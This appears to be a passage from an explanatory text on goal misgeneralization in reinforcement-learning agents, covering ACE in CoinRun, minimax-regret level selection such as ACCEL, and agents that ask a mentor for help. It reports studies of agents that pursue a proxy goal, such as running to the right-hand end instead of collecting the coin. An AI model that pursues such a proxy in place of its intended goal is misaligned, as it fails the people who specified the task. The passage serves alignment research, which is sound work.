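Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE used the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and the unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

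A person could then choose between two images, each of which scored highly under one of the candidates. This supplied a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen reward function in place of the game's reward. A "prudent" version did without the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

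| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But it had extra practice in the new levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right goal. Outsiders also can't check how much the result depends on details of the algorithm.

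Averaging the candidates helped because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end. It would not help in the simplified corridor if the coin were on the left, because reaching either end finishes the episode. Both ends would then have the same average reward.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

DivDis and ACE need inputs from the new setting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead search during training for levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. Standard training minimizes average regret over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas minimax-regret training minimizes regret on whichever mixture is worst for the policy.

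In the corridor, a policy that ignores left-hand coins with probability u has a regret of u when every coin is on the left. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, so requiring the policy to be within ε of it limits u to at most ε, however rare left-hand coins were in the original mixture. If ε = 0.05 and 90% of coins in deployment are on the left, the policy's regret there is at most 0.045. After standard training with 2% of coins on the left, its regret in the same deployment could be 0.9.

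The general proof is similar. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

In practice, an adversary (a program that chooses the training levels) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the original mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the adversary updates its regret estimates as the agent improves. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall. The adversary needs no information about the proxy, because an agent that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has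 high regret in those levels, so they accumulate in the store.

In Cheese in the Corner, standard training needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which combined ACCEL with exact calculations of the best possible return, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Exact calculations are rarely possible outside simple games, so practical methods use the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in the separating levels, so this estimate was too low, and ACCEL did worse than standard training. When the original mixture contained no separating levels, the regret-based methods succeeded only if random changes to a level could create them.

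Choosing the levels where the agent earns least does not work, because many of those levels are impossible. In Cheese in the Corner, an adversary that chose levels this way filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. Choosing by regret avoids this problem, because no policy can earn more than zero in an impossible maze, so regret there is zero.

The method also assumes that the reward function is correct in the unusual levels. If it is wrong there, the adversary may train the agent intensively on the mistake.

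### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if developers cannot produce any separating levels before deployment, an agent may need other methods, such as asking an expert for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end, and the expert was another agent that had trained with coins in random places. The first agent asked for help when it was unusually uncertain about its next move, for example when the probability of its most likely action was in the lowest fifth of the values seen in training.

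Help increased the number of coins the agent collected, but the agent mostly asked for it when it reached the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better with the same number of requests. A program that looked for anomalies in the agent's internal representation of the game did about as well as random asking.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the game images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal representation probably leaves out the coin. If so, a method that relies on that representation cannot detect that the coin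 has moved.
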